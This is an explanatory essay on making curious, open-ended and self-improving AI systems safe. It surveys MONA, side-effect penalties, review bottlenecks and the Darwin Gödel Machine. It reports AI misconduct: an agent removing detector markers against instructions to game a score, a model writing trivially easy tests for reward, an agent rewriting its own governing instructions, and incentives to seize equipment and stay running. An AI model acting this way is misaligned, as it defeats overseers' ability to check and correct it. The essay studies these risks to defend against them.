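Alexander also doubts that developers could make an AI curious in the way they intended. They might reward it for every action that looked curious and watch it uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. But it might have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting people find it. A powerful enough AI could get that certainty by destroying the solar system, because it would know everything about the empty space left behind. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would give it more to learn.

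The wish for certainty differs from the criteria in the table. An AI that seeks information gain or learning progress would have nothing to learn in an empty solar system, so it would have no reason to want one. These motives are hard to tell apart in advance, since either would have led an AI to send probes to Neptune. People can mistake one goal for another even in a very simple setting, as with the CoinRun agent, which learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

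*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* cites xAI's chatbot Grok as a practical example. Grok's developers told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them well, and it then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that an instruction to be frank can produce something very different from a love of truth. But it is weak evidence about curiosity, because the developers gave a chatbot a new instruction rather than training an agent to explore.

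Musk's fear that a moral AI could flip into its opposite is not a reason to prefer a curious one either. Alexander doubts that such flips happen often, but if they did, a curious AI could also flip and start to prefer boring things, and it might replace interesting cities with moon dust.

Alexander considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but not a complete plan for making one safe. He would start with an AI that follows orders. Developers can test obedience on ordinary office work long before anyone builds a superintelligence. He is not sure how a maximally curious AI would help with that work. Musk could order an obedient AI to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was made curious first might have no reason to obey him.

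## Limiting what a criterion can make a system do

An AI that follows orders could still use curiosity as a tool. It could compute learning progress or information gain to propose or rank subproblems while it worked, then drop the score when the job was finished. The criterion would not be the system's lasting goal or the final test of the result.

### Three ways to use one score

Suppose a manufacturer wants a plastic that stays flexible at −30 degrees and needs to know why its current one cracks. The score is information gain, and a separate bending test decides whether a new plastic is good enough. The manufacturer could use the score in three ways:

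- *Ranking by a fixed model.* A model estimates how informative each of twenty experiments would be and prints a list. A chemist chooses from it, and nobody trains the model on what happens next.
- *Reward within a short episode.* An agent runs the laboratory's equipment for one afternoon. Training rewards it for the information it gains in those four hours and for nothing later.
- *Reward over a long life.* An agent runs the laboratory for years and maximizes all the information it will ever gain. The plastic is just one source of information among many, so the criterion has become the goal.

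Now suppose the agent can borrow a second cold chamber from another team. Arranging this takes an hour in which it would otherwise have learned 1 bit, and the extra chamber adds half a bit to every later hour. An agent with a one-hour episode would lose by borrowing it. Over a four-hour afternoon, the agent gives up 1 bit and gains 1.5, so borrowing is worthwhile even in an episode this short. The long-lived agent keeps gaining for as long as it has something left to learn, and by the shutdown calculation it has a similar reason to stay switched on.

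In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for an agent that trains on one step at a time. The agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward but not any later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them.

| Arrangement | Incentives that remain |
|---|---|
| Ranking by a fixed model | None from the score, though the list may include harmful experiments |
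| Reward within a short episode | Taking equipment, running harmful experiments or corrupting the score, if this pays before the episode ends |
| Reward over a long life | All of these, plus staying in operation, stockpiling equipment and finding new questions |

The ranking model stays harmless in this respect only while its training does not depend on the effects of its lists. Retraining it on which suggestions had produced the most information would favour models whose lists steer the laboratory. Scientist AI's designers try to exclude this kind of feedback. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that their method removes only an incentive that reinforcement learning would have created. A model that had acquired a long-term goal in some other way could still pursue it.

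### Why open-ended systems are hard to control

A system that keeps building on its own results raises further problems, even if none of its parts plans far ahead. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace these problems to designers' indirect influence on such a system. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer rewards something like novelty or survival and hopes the search will eventually lead to something useful. The search may also produce agents with incentives of their own.

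Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. They do not think this gap is entirely bad, because much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, would disappear if everyone only tried to maximize their number of descendants. But if evolution had been an engineering project with reproduction as its goal, the result would count as a loss of control. An AI that departed from its designers' incentives might do so in ways people didn't like.

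Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, whereas an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control. A society that shared every scientific finding would probably innovate faster than one in which a central agency directed all research, but it would also spread methods for making weapons.

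Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) add speed to this tension between novelty and safety. In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, they argue that no system can maximize all three at once. They call the trade-off structural but do not prove that it is. A better monitor could make a system safer without slowing it down, so the trade-off is unavoidable only once developers have made full use of the tools they have.

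They also argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, which follows from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition. But the learnability condition means that overseers can in principle keep up if they can study the artifacts as fast as the system makes them.

Alignment can drift as well. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent program, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Its users noticed two weeks later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence. All the models it tested had become less safe after training with the *Absolute Zero* method on tasks they had set themselves. In another experiment, a coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of software tasks. With those notes in its context, its refusal rate for harmful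 code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Neither system was looking for novelty, and training on tasks chosen by people can also weaken a model's safeguards, so these results show a risk of self-improvement in general more than of curiosity.

When something goes wrong, the cause may be hard to trace. Small differences early in an open-ended search can grow into large ones later, so researchers may be unable to reproduce a result. Rerunning the search with one early step changed does not isolate that step's effect either, because everything after it changes too.

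### A safety certificate that expires

Sheth and colleagues express one consequence as a formula. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and let M_t be what an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

The observer certifies the system if this estimate is no higher than a limit ε. The certificate fails if there are two later times, t′ and then t*, such that

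R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose a system designs laboratory procedures, and its reviewers accept at most 0.01 expected injuries per procedure. They estimate the risk of procedure n at 0.002 × 2^(n/10), so it doubles every ten procedures as the designs become less familiar. Procedure 20 has an estimated risk of 0.008, which is acceptable, but procedure 24 has an estimated risk of about 0.0106, so the certificate covers only the first 23. If studying the first 20 brings the estimate for the next one back to 0.002, a review after every 20 procedures keeps the system within the limit. A system that designs ten procedures a day then needs a review every two days, and one that designs a hundred needs five reviews a day.

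In this example the reviewers can predict the expiry date, because both estimates use what they know at time t. The formula does not cover a danger they fail to imagine, since their estimate would stay low while the actual harm grew. Novelty alone does not make a certificate expire. For example, a system that endlessly composed new melodies might never produce a dangerous one.

### Limits on subject, budget and horizon

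The most direct remedy is to give a system one subject and a fixed allowance of time, computing power and equipment. This also limits how much an agent can gain from extra equipment. Sheth and colleagues also suggest a complexity budget, which would limit how far each artifact could differ from the last, and a rule that keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe.

Such limits can end a search too early. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues, so with a tenth of that budget it might have found nothing. Small increases in risk also add up. In the laboratory example, each procedure is only about 7% riskier than the last. And a budget does not stop a harmful experiment that uses little of it.

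A short horizon weakens the incentive to prepare for the future, but it also prevents an agent from learning to plan. MONA tries to solve this by having an overseer supply the foresight. Instead of the expected return, MONA maximizes

current reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It must not depend on what happens afterwards, or the agent could again learn to set up rewards for itself.

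In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer, so it earned high rewards for poor code. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

To use MONA with learning progress over many steps, an overseer would have to predict how much an experiment will teach the agent, rather than measure it afterward. The agent would also still have a reason to mislead the overseer. The main drawback is that the agent would not learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players thought was a blunder but which turned out to be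 brilliant. They did not recommend using MONA to train the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were still limited.

### Softer choices and smaller side effects

Heitzig and Potham's AI chooses softly, so that a small error in its score does not completely determine what it does. A simple version would pick at random from the highest-scoring options. Suppose there are 1,000 possible experiments, and one ranks first only because of a flaw in the formula. A system that always takes the top experiment will choose it every time. A system that picks at random from the top hundred will choose it one time in a hundred, though it will usually run a less informative experiment. This leaves more time to find the flaw, but leaving the flaw in place is still unsafe, because a system that makes one such choice a day has about a 97% chance of choosing that experiment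 at least once in a year.

Another remedy is to penalize side effects. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner developed with colleagues, measures them by how much an action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals. Write R(s, a) for the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) for how well the agent could do on some unrelated goal i after taking action a. The new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

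The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose borrowing the second cold chamber would earn an agent 1 bit and raise its scores on two unrelated goals from 5 to 9 and from 4 to 6. The average change is 3, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.5, which exceeds the reward, and the agent does better by leaving the chamber alone. The agent would keep the full reward for an experiment that changes neither score. Because the penalty covers gains as well as losses, it directly discourages gathering resources. It would also oppose the reward of an agent that maximized its own empowerment.

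Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method worked in small grid worlds even when the other goals were randomly generated. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the side effect was damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. The penalty used just one other goal. The table compares these agents with ones trained without a penalty.

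| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | Higher | 28% as much |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as much |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as much |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% as much |

These are good results for such a simple penalty, but its strength needs care, because the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough. The agent can also do serious damage while it is still learning. Penalties can also create bad incentives, depending on how they measure change and what they compare it with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that this method avoids three such incentives if it compares each action with doing nothing at that step, but did not rule out others. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted the penalty to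 language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replacing the other goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting λ after each mistake.

In the formula, Qᵢ is the best that any policy could achieve, so learning something does not count as a side effect. If engineers instead estimated Qᵢ from a curious agent's current skills, every useful discovery would change the estimate, and the penalty would discourage the agent from learning.

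### People as judges

OMNI also proposes letting people correct the language model that judges what is interesting. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest letting people choose which results a search builds on, change its incentives while it runs, and stop an agent that is about to do harm. In earlier work, human choices made novelty search more efficient, but nobody had tested whether they made its results safer.

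The time needed for review rises quickly with the number of artifacts. If a system produces 10,000 a day and each takes five minutes to review, about 104 people would have to review them full time. Sheth and colleagues propose inexpensive automatic monitors that pass only the worrying cases to people. If the monitors passed on one artifact in a hundred, one reviewer could almost keep up, but no person would see a danger that the monitors had missed. The reviewers' standards may also shift after long exposure to what the system makes. The judge's verdicts would then still match those of the people who trained it, but the match would be a weaker safeguard.

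### An account before reuse

The last remedy is to let a system reuse an artifact only if it comes with an explanation of how it works. Shao and colleagues showed a clear need for something like this when they found that agents that wrote tools for one task and reused them in others created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. For example, a tool that is safe for sharing public files can leak private ones if an agent applies it to a new task without checking who can see the results.

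This rule would be a small step towards automating design, which Flint proposed at the end of *Search versus design*. He suggested starting either by modifying machine-learning algorithms so that they also produce stories, or by studying human engineers closely and automating parts of their work. He found factorization the most mysterious part to automate, and offered no experiments.

The idea could serve as a rule for reuse without a full theory of design. Before a tool entered the shared library, a second model could take the prediction test using only the tool's description, and also list what data the tool could reach. The system would reject the tool if the predictions failed. Results would also be easier to trace, since every artifact would have a record of what it was supposed to do.

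The rule would slow the system down and exclude useful artifacts that have no short explanation. It would also depend on the choice of inputs, because a description can predict a tool's ordinary behaviour but miss a rare case that matters. For an important tool, people would have to inspect the mechanism too.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some of these remedies have already met a working system. Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Jenny Zhang, who also led the work on OMNI, and her colleagues replaced them with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code:

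1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well on a coding benchmark and have few offspring so far.
2. The parent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark.
4. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

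After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and procedures. Versions without the archive did worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

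The archive made the search open-ended, but the agents were scored on benchmarks written by people and received no reward for curiosity or novelty. The preference for parents with few offspring influenced where the system searched next without affecting how well an agent scored.

The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, and allowed it to change only its own code. They could trace each change through the archive, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents. They found no harmful behaviour, but one agent gamed a metric in a separate experiment that aimed to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The detector for these false claims relied on markers that the agent's code added to its records. The agent removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without solving the problem.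 The researchers had hidden the detector's code, and they report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

An external score therefore does not prevent gaming, any more than Eurisko's internal one did. The record of changes let the researchers see how the agent had gamed the score. But requiring an account of this change might not have blocked it, because a comment in the new code accurately described it as a switch to a more structured format and did not mention that it disabled the detector. A useful account would have to cover an artifact's effects on the system that checks it.

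Later systems have gone further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, guides its search with a measure that covers an agent and all its descendants, called its clade. This lengthens the selection horizon, since an agent can do well because of what happens generations later. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. The researchers kept the final evaluation tests out of the agents' reach, but acknowledge that this does not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search. They also warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them.

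Without being asked, one of these agents wrote a tool to measure learning progress. The tool subtracts the average score of an earlier five agents from the average of the latest five, and the agent uses the difference to help decide which line of changes to continue. In the main experiments, the agents could not alter how the system chose parents or scored their offspring, so the agent's measure could influence what it tried next but not whether the result counted as a success.
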